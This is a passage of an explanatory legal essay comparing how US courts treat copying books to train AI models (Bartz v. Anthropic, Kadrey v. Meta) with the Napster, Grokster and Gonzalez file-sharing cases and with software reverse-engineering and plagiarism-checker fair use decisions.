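# How courts treat copying for AI training and the distribution of copies, from Napster to 2026

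## Which acts copyright covers, from a downloaded file to a trained model

Copyright gives the author of a book or song control over certain acts, chiefly copying it and distributing copies to the public. Companies copy millions of books to train large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2025 two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this copying was fair use, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*. Both found that the copying had a new purpose, and in neither case had readers received copies of the plaintiffs' books from the model. Napster and the file-sharing services that followed it lost in court because they served people who swapped whole songs to listen to them, which is the ordinary use of a song.

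The contrast has limits. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that downloading a song through Napster was infringement even for a user who shared nothing. Alsup refused to excuse the library of pirated books built by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, although the case against it did not depend on Anthropic distributing any of them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Chhabria ruled for Meta in the absence of evidence that AI-written books would dilute the market for the plaintiffs' books. In September 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training found no fair use, even though the public never saw the copied text.

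### The exclusive rights and the meaning of "copies"

Congress listed the copyright owner's rights in 17 U.S.C. §106, *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*. The two that matter most here are the reproduction right and the distribution right. The reproduction right is the right "to reproduce the copyrighted work in copies or phonorecords". A phonorecord is an object that holds recorded sound, such as a CD or a hard drive with a music file on it. The distribution right is the right to distribute copies or phonorecords "to the public by sale or other transfer of ownership", or by renting or lending them. The list also covers adaptations, which the statute calls derivative works, and public performance and display.

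Andrea Bartz, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Anthropic, wrote the novel *The Herd*. Photocopying it and leaving the photocopy in a drawer involves only the reproduction right, while selling pirated paperbacks of it that somebody else printed involves only the distribution right. Either act infringes copyright unless a defence excuses it, and making the photocopy infringes even if nobody else ever sees it.

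Section 101 of the same title of the U.S. Code defines "copies" as physical objects, other than phonorecords, that hold a work "fixed by any method now known or later developed". It must be possible for the work to be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" from the object, either directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A disk holding *The Herd* as an e-book is therefore a copy, even though people need a machine to read it.

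A work is "fixed" only if it remains in place for more than a transitory period. The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, compares two appeals court decisions on this point in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). In 1993, one court found that a technician had made a copy by loading software into a computer's working memory long enough to diagnose faults. In 2008, another court found no copy where a buffer held pieces of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds.

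### Who is liable, and for how much

Whoever does the copying or distributing is the direct infringer. The copyright owner does not have to prove intent, as the law firm Thompson Coburn explains in *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026). Secondary liability is liability for infringement that someone else committed, so it requires a direct infringer.

Secondary liability comes in two kinds. Vicarious liability falls on a party that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Courts have applied it to the owners of venues where musicians played songs without a licence. Contributory liability falls on a party that meant its product or service to be used for infringement. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court confined it to providers that induce infringement or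 sell a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox, an internet provider, had received 163,148 notices about infringement on its subscribers' connections and, by Sony's count, had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement. The Court held that Cox's knowledge of the infringement was not enough to make it liable. Before this ruling, lower courts had also imposed liability on parties that knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

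An owner who wins may choose statutory damages, which require no proof of actual loss. Under 17 U.S.C. § 504, *Remedies for infringement*, the ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and the minimum drops to $200 if it was innocent. The owner receives one award per work, however many times one infringer copied it, so Bartz would receive a single award for Anthropic's five pirated copies of *The Herd*. The award for one novel is modest, but a million works at the $750 minimum come to $750 million. In the Cox case, 10,017 works exposed the company to damages of up to $1.5 billion.

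### The four fair use factors

Fair use began as a doctrine that judges made, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. It is a defence, so the party that copied has to prove it. A judge must consider at least four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the copier. Transformative use, meaning use with a purpose or character different from the original's, counts in the copier's favour.
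2. The nature of the work. Fair use is harder to establish for a novel or a song than for a factual work, and harder for an unpublished work than for a published one.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was. Taking all of it weighs against fair use, though courts have accepted whole copies where the purpose reasonably called for them.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. A copy that people use in place of buying the original does the most damage here.

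Judges weigh the factors together in light of copyright's purpose, with no set formula, so two courts can look at similar facts and disagree.

A judge must first decide which use to examine. The Supreme Court held in 2023, in a dispute over Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded from this that the different uses of a work during AI development should be considered separately. The music company Rightsify took the opposite view, telling the Office that only the end purpose should matter because developers assemble training sets for the sake of a commercial model. A sufficiently novel product could excuse the whole chain of uses, including a download from a pirate site, only if everything a developer does with *The Herd* counts as one use.

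### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function, which the U.S. Copyright Office explains with a simpler one, 2x + 5. This function has the form ax + b and two parameters, 2 and 5. Changing the parameters to 4 and 7 usually changes the output for a given input. A language model has billions of parameters, called weights, which start as random numbers.

Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each assigned a number. The model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The Office's example is a speech from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". After "There are few", an untrained model is no better than chance at predicting "people". The training program compares the prediction with the word Austen wrote and adjusts the model's weights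 slightly to make "people" a little more probable there. It does this for each token in the passage, then for other passages, some of which open the same way but continue differently.

For a passage of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the model computes P(tₖ | t₁ … tₖ₋₁), the probability of each token given the ones before it. Training raises these probabilities across the whole collection. Google researchers reported in 2022 that they had trained a model on over two billion documents, four million of them books.

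Training is meant to produce a model that can handle sentences that were not in the training text, but it rewards exact prediction of that text. A model can encode some passages so fully in its weights that it can reproduce them word for word. This is called memorisation, and how often it happens is disputed.

### One novel and one song

Alsup found that at least one book by each plaintiff had passed through every stage of Anthropic's process. Suppose Bartz's was *The Herd*. The table compares each step in that book's path with the sharing of a song between two Napster users, and lists the right each act involves, leaving aside any defences.

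| Act | *The Herd* and a language model | A song on Napster |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the file | Reproduction: the developer, directly | Reproduction: the user who downloads, directly |
| Keeping it | No separate right, but the reason for keeping it affects fair use | No separate right until the user lists it for others |
| Copying it for training | Reproduction: the developer, directly | No counterpart |
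| Holding the weights | Reproduction, if the weights contain the text: the developer and anyone else who copies them | No counterpart |
| Producing output, or sending the file on | Reproduction, if the output repeats the text: user or developer, not settled | Distribution: the user who offers the file, directly; Napster, secondarily |

**Acquiring the file.** Anthropic took *The Herd* from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, two "shadow libraries" that offer books online without the owners' permission. Each download created a new file on Anthropic's machines, so Anthropic made the copy. The distribution right concerns whoever offered the file to the public. It can also concern a developer that uses BitTorrent, because BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another and may upload pieces at the same time.

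Anthropic later bought the novel in print. Buying a book involves none of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, and the buyer may resell or destroy it, but scanning it makes a copy. Anthropic or its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. Alsup excused the copying because the digital copy replaced the print one.

**Keeping it in a library.** Section 106 does not list possession among the copyright owner's exclusive rights, so storing the file is not a further infringement, although backing it up or converting it to another format makes more copies. Deleting the file does little to help the developer, because any infringement occurred when it was downloaded. Storage matters mainly as evidence of the copy's purpose. Anthropic planned to keep its books "forever", including those it had decided not to train on, and Alsup treated building a permanent library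 as a separate use.

**Copying it for training.** Anthropic's engineers made a working copy of each book they selected, then a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, then a tokenised copy, which the system copied repeatedly during training. The company said it would be impractical even to estimate the total. The reproduction right covers all these copies, except perhaps fragments that pass through memory too quickly to count as fixed. The developer made the copies whether or not anyone outside the company reads them, but Alsup gave weight to the fact that nobody does when he found the training use fair.

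**Holding the weights.** Whether copyright covers this act depends on what the weights retain. If the model can produce long passages of *The Herd* that the user did not type in, the text must exist in the weights in some form, the U.S. Copyright Office reasoned, and there is a strong argument that copying the weights implicates the reproduction right. If the weights retain nothing substantial of Bartz's expression, copying them does not implicate her rights. Courts disagree on whether weights can meet the definition of "copies".

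This matters to more than the company that trained the model. Meta, Microsoft and Google have all published model weights for anyone to download, and the Copyright Office noted that one version of Meta's Llama 3 was downloaded over six million times in a month. If a file of weights contained a novel, everyone who downloaded the file would have copied the novel, and publishing it would look a lot like distribution.

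**Producing output.** A chatbot that printed a chapter of *The Herd* would clearly reproduce the book, and one that printed a close reworking might create an unauthorised derivative work. A new story with a similar style or premise would not infringe, because copyright does not cover ideas or methods of writing. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege any infringing output, and Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users.

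If there had been such output, it would not be obvious who made the copy, because a user would have typed the request and the company's computers would have carried it out. The Office left the allocation of liability to a later part of its study. If courts treat the user as the direct infringer, the company faces only secondary liability, which the Congressional Research Service expects to be harder to establish against AI companies after the Cox decision.

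A Napster user copied a CD onto a hard drive as an MP3, a compressed sound file, and saved it in a folder that Napster's software read. The software sent only the file's name to Napster's servers. When a second user searched for the title, the server provided the first user's internet address, and the song went directly from one home computer to the other. The Ninth Circuit held that users who listed files for others to copy violated the distribution right and that users who downloaded them violated the reproduction right. It found that neither was fair use, because the second user got the same song for the same purpose without paying for it.

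Napster never stored the music on its own servers, so the record companies had to show that its users were infringing copyright and that Napster was liable for their infringement. Bartz did not have to show that Anthropic was liable for anyone else's infringement, because Anthropic had made the copies itself.

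## Napster and the file-sharing cases, 1999 to 2005

Napster could be liable only if its users were infringing copyright, so its main defence was that they were not. It argued that people who downloaded songs to try them out, or to hear music they already owned, were making fair use of the recordings. It relied on two cases that copyright owners had lost, one in the Supreme Court about videotape recorders and one in the Ninth Circuit about portable music players. The Ninth Circuit replied that the home copying in those cases had not involved distribution to the public. This reply is the best evidence for the view that the file-sharing cases depended on distribution. But courts in the same years also held a company liable for copies on its own servers, and a music fan liable for songs she had downloaded for herself, which counts against that view.

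### Taping television at home

Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home videotape recorder that could record one channel while its owner watched another or was out. They sought damages and an end to sales, but nothing from the viewers who did the taping. In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony.

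The studios argued that Sony was liable because it sold the machine knowing that some buyers would use it to infringe. The majority adapted a rule from patent law and held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court therefore needed to find one substantial lawful use, and it found time-shifting, which means recording a programme to watch it once later and then erasing it. Some copyright owners did not mind this, according to testimony from representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey, and from Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day.

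Taping without permission was harder to defend, but the majority held that it was fair use. The Court would have presumed harm from a commercial use, but viewers taped for private, noncommercial purposes, so the studios had to prove that harm was likely. They could not, because they admitted that they had not been harmed yet, and their experts conceded that time-shifting would do "not a great deal of harm" if viewers did not keep the tapes. Copying whole programmes mattered little because the broadcaster had already invited viewers to watch them in full for free.

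Two limits on this ruling became important once people began copying music over the internet. No one at the trial raised the question of viewers giving their tapes to other people, so the Court did not consider it. The finding of fair use also covered only time-shifting. Surveys by both sides showed that a substantial number of owners also kept libraries of tapes (one witness had about 100), but the Court's majority needed only one lawful use to decide the case and did not rule on whether keeping a library was fair.

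Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented, thought that home taping infringed because the law forbids making "even a single unauthorized copy" unless an exception applies. The wording of the statute supports him. Congress gave copyright owners control over performing a work "publicly", which leaves people free to watch a film at home with their families, but it put no such limit on the right to make copies. The majority relied on fair use and did not hold that private copies fall outside the reproduction right. Viewers would not have needed fair use if their taping had fallen outside the studios' rights.

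### A portable player and a server full of CDs

In June 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel extended the idea of shifting from television to music in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc.* (O'Scannlain, 1999). The case concerned the Rio, a portable player the size of an audio cassette that held about an hour of music. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record companies, tried to stop its sale under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act requires makers of "digital audio recording devices" to pay royalties and to build in a system that controls copies of copies. It defines such a device partly by what it copies from. The court found that a computer's hard drive did not qualify as a source because it holds programs as well as music. Since the Rio took its files from a hard drive, the Act did not cover it.

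O'Scannlain added that this result suited the Act's purpose of protecting private home recording. The Rio only let people "space-shift" files already on their computers, much as Betamax owners had time-shifted programmes, and he called such copying "paradigmatic noncommercial personal use". Napster later cited this passage as a holding that space-shifting is fair use. This overstates the passage, because the court was interpreting the 1992 Act and did not apply the four fair use factors. The Rio also could not send files to a computer, to another device or over the internet, although an owner could take out a memory card and play it in another Rio.

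On 12 January 2000 MP3.com launched My.MP3.com, a space-shifting service that promised subscribers they could listen to their CDs anywhere with an internet connection. The company bought tens of thousands of popular CDs and copied them onto its servers. To play the company's copy of a CD, a subscriber first had to either put their own disc into a computer for a few seconds to show ownership or buy the CD from one of the company's partner shops. MP3.com described this as the functional equivalent of storing its customers' own discs for them.

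Jed Rakoff, a district judge in New York, ruled against MP3.com within four months of the service's launch and gave his reasons in *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.* (2000). The service was commercial, since MP3.com hoped to sell advertising once it had enough subscribers, and Rakoff found that sending the same recordings through another medium was not transformative. The songs were creative works, and the company had copied each one in full.

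On market harm, Rakoff rejected MP3.com's argument that its service could only help CD sales because every subscriber had to own or buy the CD. He ruled that a benefit to CD sales did not entitle the company to take over a separate market, the licensing of recordings for use online. The record companies had already begun to sign such licences, and the law would have protected them even if they had preferred to stay out of that market.

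MP3.com infringed directly by copying albums onto its own servers. Its subscribers did not exchange music with one another, and in principle each could stream only albums they already owned or had just bought. Because the company played its copies to subscribers, the case leaves open how a court would treat copies that nobody hears.

### What Napster's users did

Napster's servers held a directory of file names, while the songs passed directly between users' computers. The directory listed only the files of people who were logged on. Users could search it by artist or title, or keep a "hotlist" of favourite users and browse their folders when they were online. The servers searched only the names people had given their files, so a search could miss a song if its title was misspelled.

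Eighteen record companies sued Napster on 6 December 1999. The following July, Marilyn Hall Patel, the trial judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction ordering Napster to stop helping people copy the plaintiffs' music while the case went on. Patel (2000) placed the dispute on "the boundary between sharing and theft, personal use and the unauthorized worldwide distribution" of music. Napster admitted that its users were transferring as many as 10,000 files a second. Up to 87 per cent of the files on offer may have been under copyright, and the plaintiffs may have owned or administered more than 70 per cent.

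The appeal came before any trial, so the judges asked only whether the record companies were likely to win, and they accepted Patel's findings of fact unless those were clearly wrong. Napster did not dispute on appeal that its users' conduct was direct infringement unless a defence excused it. The Ninth Circuit held in two sentences that users who listed files violated the distribution right and those who downloaded them violated the reproduction right. The holding on listing has proved more contentious, because courts have disagreed over whether merely making a file available counts as distribution.

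### Why the downloads were not fair use

The Ninth Circuit began with the purpose of the use. Downloading a song as an MP3 does not transform it, because it sounds much the same and serves the same listener. Patel had also called the use commercial, although no money changed hands, because a person sending a file to an anonymous stranger could not claim a personal use, and the person receiving it got for free something that people ordinarily have to buy. Only the first reason concerns distribution. The Ninth Circuit found no clear error in either, but its own explanation relied on the money saved. It held that repeated and exploitative copying to avoid paying for authorised copies was commercial, even if nobody offered the copies for sale. In the Betamax case, home recording had been treated as noncommercial, which was a large part of why it was found to be fair use.

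The court dealt briefly with the next two factors, the nature of the work and the amount copied. Songs are creative works, and a file transfer copies the whole of each one. The judges acknowledged that copying a whole work can still be fair, citing the time-shifting in *Sony* as an example.

The two sides' experts disagreed about market harm. For the record companies, E. Deborah Jay surveyed college students about why they used Napster and how it affected their music buying. Michael Fine, who ran the sales-tracking firm Soundscan, found that online sharing had reduced album sales in college markets. David Teece studied the companies' plans to sell downloads. Napster's expert, Peter Fader, reported that file-sharing stimulated more CD sales than it displaced. Patel declined to rely on Fader, who had done little to oversee the survey behind his report and had included little objective data.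 She also had some doubts about Fine's methods but kept his study in evidence.

The courts found that Napster harmed record companies in two ways. It reduced CD sales among college students, and it made it harder for the companies to start charging for downloads, a business in which they had already invested considerable money. The evidence of lost sales covered only one group of users, and a full trial might have led to a different finding. The finding about paid downloads was stronger because it did not depend on CD sales. Songs are harder to sell when the same songs are free elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit cited Judge Rakoff for the principle that the companies would have kept their right to develop the download market even if Napster had increased CD sales.

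### Sampling and space-shifting

Napster then argued that this general finding should not apply to particular uses. It claimed that some users were only sampling, or downloading a song to decide whether to buy it. The court compared this with the samples that record companies allowed. Those lasted 30 to 60 seconds, or were whole songs that stopped working after a short time, and the companies collected royalties on the samples that retail sites offered. Napster users got the full song and kept it. The evidence also supported Patel's finding that the more music these users downloaded, the less likely they were to buy the CDs.

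Space-shifting was the more appealing claim. It covered people who used Napster to get at music they already owned on CD and had therefore already paid for. If a Betamax owner could shift a programme to another hour, as in *Sony*, and a Rio owner could shift a song to another device, as in *Diamond*, it was not obvious why a CD owner could not shift an album to another computer. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in the passage on which the distribution theory chiefly depends. It held that *Sony* and *Diamond* did not help Napster because the shifting in those cases did not "simultaneously involve distribution of the copyrighted material" to the public at large. The Rio's owner moved a song between her own machines, and most Betamax owners watched their tapes at home. A Napster user who listed her CD to reach it from elsewhere also made it "available to millions of other individuals".

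Later discussion relies heavily on this passage, but it is narrower than it looks. The judges had already considered all four fair use factors and found that Napster's users were not fair users. They had also rejected the sampling defence, chiefly because the copies were permanent and harmed the market. They raised distribution to answer one remaining defence, and that answer works best in the case they described, where an owner lists her own files. The quoted reason does not fit well when a CD owner downloads somebody else's copy and lists nothing, because she has distributed nothing herself. The court also supported its answer by citing *MP3.com*, where the service lost even though subscribers had to show that they owned the CD.

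The record companies suing Napster did not object to its chat rooms or to the distribution of songs with the artists' permission, so the case never threatened those uses.

Napster also argued that the Audio Home Recording Act protected its users. The Act bars copyright suits over a consumer's noncommercial use of certain recording equipment to make musical recordings, and Napster contended that swapping MP3 files was such a use. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument based on its own decision in *Diamond*, which had interpreted the Act to exclude computers and their hard drives. That interpretation had kept the Rio on sale, but it also meant that the Act did not protect people who downloaded songs to a computer.

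### Napster's liability for its users

Patel had thought that Napster could not rely on the *Sony* rule because so much of its use was infringing. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It said she should have considered what the system was capable of, including lawful uses that might develop later, and it would not hold Napster liable just because people could use file-sharing technology to infringe.

Sony had no further contact with a Betamax after selling it, whereas Napster ran an index that its users needed for every search. Napster also knew of specific infringing files on that index. The RIAA had notified it of more than 12,000, and some of the songs were still available. Sean Parker, one of Napster's founders, had written of a need to stay ignorant of users' real names because they were "exchanging pirated music". This knowledge and the service's material help to its users made Napster a contributory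 infringer under the test that courts applied before the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2026.

The *Sony* rule was no defence to vicarious liability. Napster's future revenue depended on the size of its user base, and more music attracted more users. It had reserved the right to close anyone's account for any reason, and it could search its own index for infringing titles as easily as the record companies could. But Napster could not see inside the files on users' computers, so the court held that its duty to police extended only to file names.

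The Ninth Circuit sent the injunction back for Patel to narrow to fit these findings, because her order had put the whole burden of preventing infringement on Napster. Record companies would first have to tell Napster which works and files were infringing, and Napster would then have to block them and monitor its index as well as it could. Napster had asked to pay royalties instead of facing an injunction, but the judges refused because that would have forced the record companies to do business with it on terms they had not chosen.

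### Software without an index

Both kinds of liability were tied to the central index, which gave Napster its knowledge and its control. Seltzer's *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* recounts how programmers quickly responded by building file-sharing systems without one. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let users' computers find one another's files without a Napster-style central directory. When film and music companies sued, the Ninth Circuit held that neither firm was liable for what its users did. According to the Congressional Research Service, no court had previously shielded a file-sharing software company in a case about music piracy.

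The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 2005. *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (Souter, 2005) set out the rule known as inducement. A party that distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the resulting infringement. The copyright owner must prove that the party intended infringement, that it distributed something suitable for infringing use, and that recipients actually infringed.

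Souter found plenty of evidence of intent. Both firms had set out to attract former Napster users, who were known to want free copyrighted music. Neither had tried to develop filters. Both sold advertising, so their income grew with use of their software, which most people used to infringe. Souter did not think the missing filters or the advertising would have been enough to show intent without the evidence that the firms had sought infringers as customers. People also used the software to infringe "on a gigantic scale", as the Court put it in its summary. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, and the trial court later held that StreamCast had induced infringement.

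The Court left the *Sony* rule unchanged, though two concurring opinions debated whether it should be reconsidered, according to a 2005 article on the legal site Mondaq. A firm that sells a product with substantial lawful uses can still rely on *Sony* if the only complaint against it is that some customers misuse the product. A firm that encouraged the misuse loses that protection under the inducement rule.

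Grokster and StreamCast distributed software, which they were free to give away, and their users distributed the songs. The companies' liability came from their purpose in supplying the software. It also depended on their users having infringed, which the Court had little need to examine because the dispute was about the companies.

### Songs downloaded for one listener

Six months later the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, had to decide whether a user who downloaded music was infringing copyright, as everyone had assumed. Easterbrook (2005), in *BMG Music v. Gonzalez*, began by observing that the Supreme Court's decision in *Grokster* rested on the belief that people who "post or download" music files are themselves infringers. Cecilia Gonzalez, who had used another file-sharing program, KaZaA, denied this and argued that her downloads were fair use. Schruers and Band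 (2006), in an article also called *BMG Music v. Gonzalez*, noted that no federal appeals court had previously considered the liability of a specific individual user.

*BMG v. Cecilia Gonzalez* (Patry, 2005) reports that Gonzalez downloaded more than 1,370 songs in the few weeks after she got high-speed internet access. The suit concerned 30 songs that she admitted she had never owned in a legitimate copy. The trial judge awarded $22,500, the statutory minimum of $750 per song. Gonzalez said she had been sampling music to decide what to buy, and the appeals court had to accept her account because the trial judge had ruled without a trial.

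Easterbrook rejected the comparison with the Betamax because a broadcaster had paid for a licence that covered one showing, and the viewer only moved that showing to another time, whereas nobody had licensed the files on KaZaA for even one hearing. Gonzalez had also kept the songs, including those she decided not to buy, and Easterbrook wrote that a song kept on a hard drive for future listening is "a direct substitute for a purchased copy".

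The statutory factors also weighed against Gonzalez. She had copied whole songs, when copying more than a couplet or two is ordinarily too much, and shops sold many of them individually. Her best argument was that sampling songs before buying them is good advertising. Easterbrook replied that recorded music sales had fallen by about 30 per cent in four years as file-sharing grew, though he conceded that other economic causes might have contributed. The decline is weak evidence of harm from her downloads, or even from downloading in general. His stronger argument was that listeners could already try music on the radio or through authorised previews that left no copy behind, and that copyright owners, not their customers, were entitled to decide how to promote their songs.

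Gonzalez also asked for lower damages, arguing that she had not known she was infringing. The court held that she could not receive the reduction for innocent infringers because the published CDs carried copyright notices, even though she had seen only the files.

The award covered only downloading, and the court found infringement without relying on whether anyone had copied songs from Gonzalez's computer. Patry pointed out that Easterbrook went further than the case required by declaring all of the thousand-odd downloads unlawful. That would include songs Gonzalez said she already owned on CD, which raises the space-shifting defence again. The damages concerned only the 30 songs she had never owned, so this wider statement did not affect the result, and a later court would have more freedom to depart from it.

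### How much depended on distribution

Copying can be unlawful even without distribution. Gonzalez lost despite distributing nothing, and so would a Napster user who downloaded songs without listing any. The table groups the copies in these cases by who else could access them. It omits *Grokster*, where the Court focused on the software companies' intent.

| Case and copy | Who else could get at the copy | Result |
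|---|---|---|
| *Sony*: a tape of a free broadcast | Nobody, on the facts at trial | Fair use, if the viewer watched once and erased it |
| *Diamond*: a song moved from a computer to the same owner's player | Nobody, unless the owner handed over a memory card | Noncommercial personal use under the 1992 Act |
| *MP3.com*: CDs copied to a company's servers | Subscribers who had shown that they owned the CD or had bought it | Infringement of the reproduction right |
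| *Napster*: a song listed on the index | Any user online | Infringement of the distribution right |
| *Napster*: a song downloaded | Nobody, unless the downloader listed it | Infringement of the reproduction right |
| *Gonzalez*: songs kept on a home computer | The court did not need to decide | Infringement of the reproduction right |

The results only partly follow the middle column. They fit better with whether the copy replaced something that the copyright owner sold or could license. A Betamax owner had already received the programme free, with the copyright owner's permission. Gonzalez avoided buying songs that were on sale, and MP3.com avoided paying for licences that the record companies were beginning to grant. On this account, the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, mattered more than distribution, and an infringing copy could harm the copyright owner without leaving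 one person's computer.

Distribution still mattered, because one person who lists a song can supply everyone else on the network, while one who only keeps it costs the record company about one sale at most. Napster's users could therefore exchange thousands of files a second, and record companies sued the services that connected them before suing people like Gonzalez. The Ninth Circuit also cited this distribution as its reason for refusing to treat Napster's users like people who record television at home.

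A better version of the distribution theory looks at where the files came from. Every downloader in these cases received files that someone else had distributed unlawfully, and Easterbrook counted it against Gonzalez that the files on KaZaA had been illegal from the start. But this version cannot account for MP3.com, which had bought its CDs from shops or suppliers and lost because of what it did with them. None of the three courts that dealt with music copying after *Diamond* heard a case against someone who had ripped her own CD and kept the file to herself. *Diamond* suggests that she would have a good defence, and *Sony* shows that some private copying is fair. The cases therefore establish that keeping a copy to oneself is not a defence on its own, but not that every private copy infringes.

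All the copies in these cases were made to let somebody listen to the song. MP3.com had relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions that excused companies for copying software while they developed their own products. Rakoff distinguished those decisions because the software companies had copied to make something new, whereas MP3.com had copied CDs to send out the same music again.

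## Copying whole works without showing them to the public, 1992 to 2024

AI developers now rely on a line of cases that begins with the two software decisions that did not help MP3.com. In both, a company copied a rival's program in full, studied the copy in private and sold a product containing little or none of the rival's code. Courts later gave similar treatment to a plagiarism checker that stored students' essays and to search engines built on scans of millions of books. The courts excused the copying as fair use, and none held that copying out of public view falls outside the reproduction right. Each copier therefore had to justify its copying on the facts of its own case.

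### Taking apart a rival's software

Sega sold the Genesis games console and licensed other companies to write games for it. Accolade decided against a licence because it would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Instead, Accolade bought a console and three Sega cartridges. Its engineers converted the machine code on the cartridges into source code, which programmers can read. They printed and annotated it, then ran modified versions to find out what a game needed to work on the console. They described these requirements in a manual, which Accolade used to adapt its own games. The public saw only those games. According to Accolade's employees, the only Sega code in them was a header of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

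In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Accolade first argued that copying during development cannot infringe unless the finished product resembles the original. Reinhardt (1992) rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit. The engineers' files and printouts met the statutory definition of copies, and section 106 makes no exception for copies made early in development. Intermediate copying can therefore infringe "regardless of whether the end product of the copying also infringes".

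Accolade won on fair use. It had copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games compatible with the console, and copyright does not protect the purely functional parts of a program. People cannot read machine code, so the engineers had to copy the entire programs to find those parts. Reinhardt also counted the increase in independently written games for the console as a public benefit. Accolade did compete with Sega, but players usually buy more than one game, and he distinguished entering a market from taking over the market for a particular work. Copying entire programs counted only slightly against Accolade because its final use of them was so limited.

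The holding applies where this conversion, which programmers call disassembly, is "the only way to gain access" to the unprotected parts and the copier has a legitimate reason to want them. Reinhardt stressed that software is unusual in this respect. Anyone can learn the system in an accounting textbook by reading it, without copying it. *Sega* is therefore an awkward precedent for copying books, because their facts and ideas are open to any reader. A computer, however, cannot process a book without copying it. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, a comment on a 2025 AI ruling, Sag objects that whether copying is "necessary" depends on how generally one frames the question.

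Eight years later the Ninth Circuit applied *Sega* to the Virtual Game Station, a program that let people play Sony PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Engineers at Connectix, which made the program, had extracted the PlayStation's built-in operating software from a console they bought, and they copied it again each time they restarted their computers. The finished product contained none of Sony's code. Sony argued that the engineers could have done the work with fewer copies. Canby (2000), in *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.*, replied that the method had to be necessary but the number of times they used it did not, because otherwise the result might depend on whether they left their computers running overnight.

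Canby called the Virtual Game Station "modestly transformative" because it ran the games in new places using entirely new code. He accepted that Sony might lose console sales but held that this did not defeat fair use, because Sony's copyright in its operating software gave it no monopoly over machines that could play its games.

One Connectix engineer had also downloaded a copy of Sony's software from the internet, at first to test a tool he had written. Canby did not decide whether the download infringed. He wrote in a footnote that damages would be an adequate remedy if it did, and that the download had mattered too little to justify stopping sales. The finding of fair use covered the copies made from the purchased console. An AI developer can therefore cite *Connectix* to defend repeated private copying, but the case offers much less support for downloading the source material from an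 unauthorised site.

In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the copied code stayed in the product. Google had built Android, its phone operating system, so that people who knew the Java programming language could write apps for it. It copied about 11,500 lines of Java's "declaring code", the labels that programmers use to call up ready-made tasks, and wrote its own code to carry out most of those tasks. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright protected the labels and ruled 6–2 that Google's use was fair. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that programmers had already learned the labels and that Google had taken what they needed to apply their skills on a new platform. The copied lines made up 0.4 per cent of the Java interface, and the evidence suggested that Java's owner was poorly placed to succeed in smartphones anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Google had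 ruined Oracle's market.

*Oracle* shows that a copier can win even if it makes the copied material public, provided people use the material to make something new. But the majority considered declaring code further from the core of copyright than most computer programs, because its value came largely from the time programmers had spent learning it. Novels and songs are at the core. Even Sag, who generally favours applying these precedents to AI, accepts that software may merit special treatment.

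### Student essays in a plagiarism checker

The next case involved creative writing submitted to Turnitin, a service schools used to check whether students had written their own work. The software turned each essay into a digital fingerprint and compared it with material on the internet, in commercial databases and in essays other students had submitted. The teacher received a report estimating how much of the essay was unoriginal. If the school chose archiving, Turnitin kept the whole essay to compare with later submissions. About 7,000 institutions subscribed, and their students submitted some 125,000 papers a day.

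Four high-school students sued iParadigms, the company behind Turnitin. Two schools required their students to use the service or receive a zero, and three of the plaintiffs had submitted papers with a note objecting to archiving. In *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, Traxler (2009) ruled for the company, writing for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states. The students argued that storing an unaltered essay could not transform it. Traxler answered that a use can be transformative in function even if it leaves the work unchanged, and that Turnitin's use was "completely unrelated to expressive content". The works included fiction and poetry, but the court gave this little weight because the software only compared typed characters.

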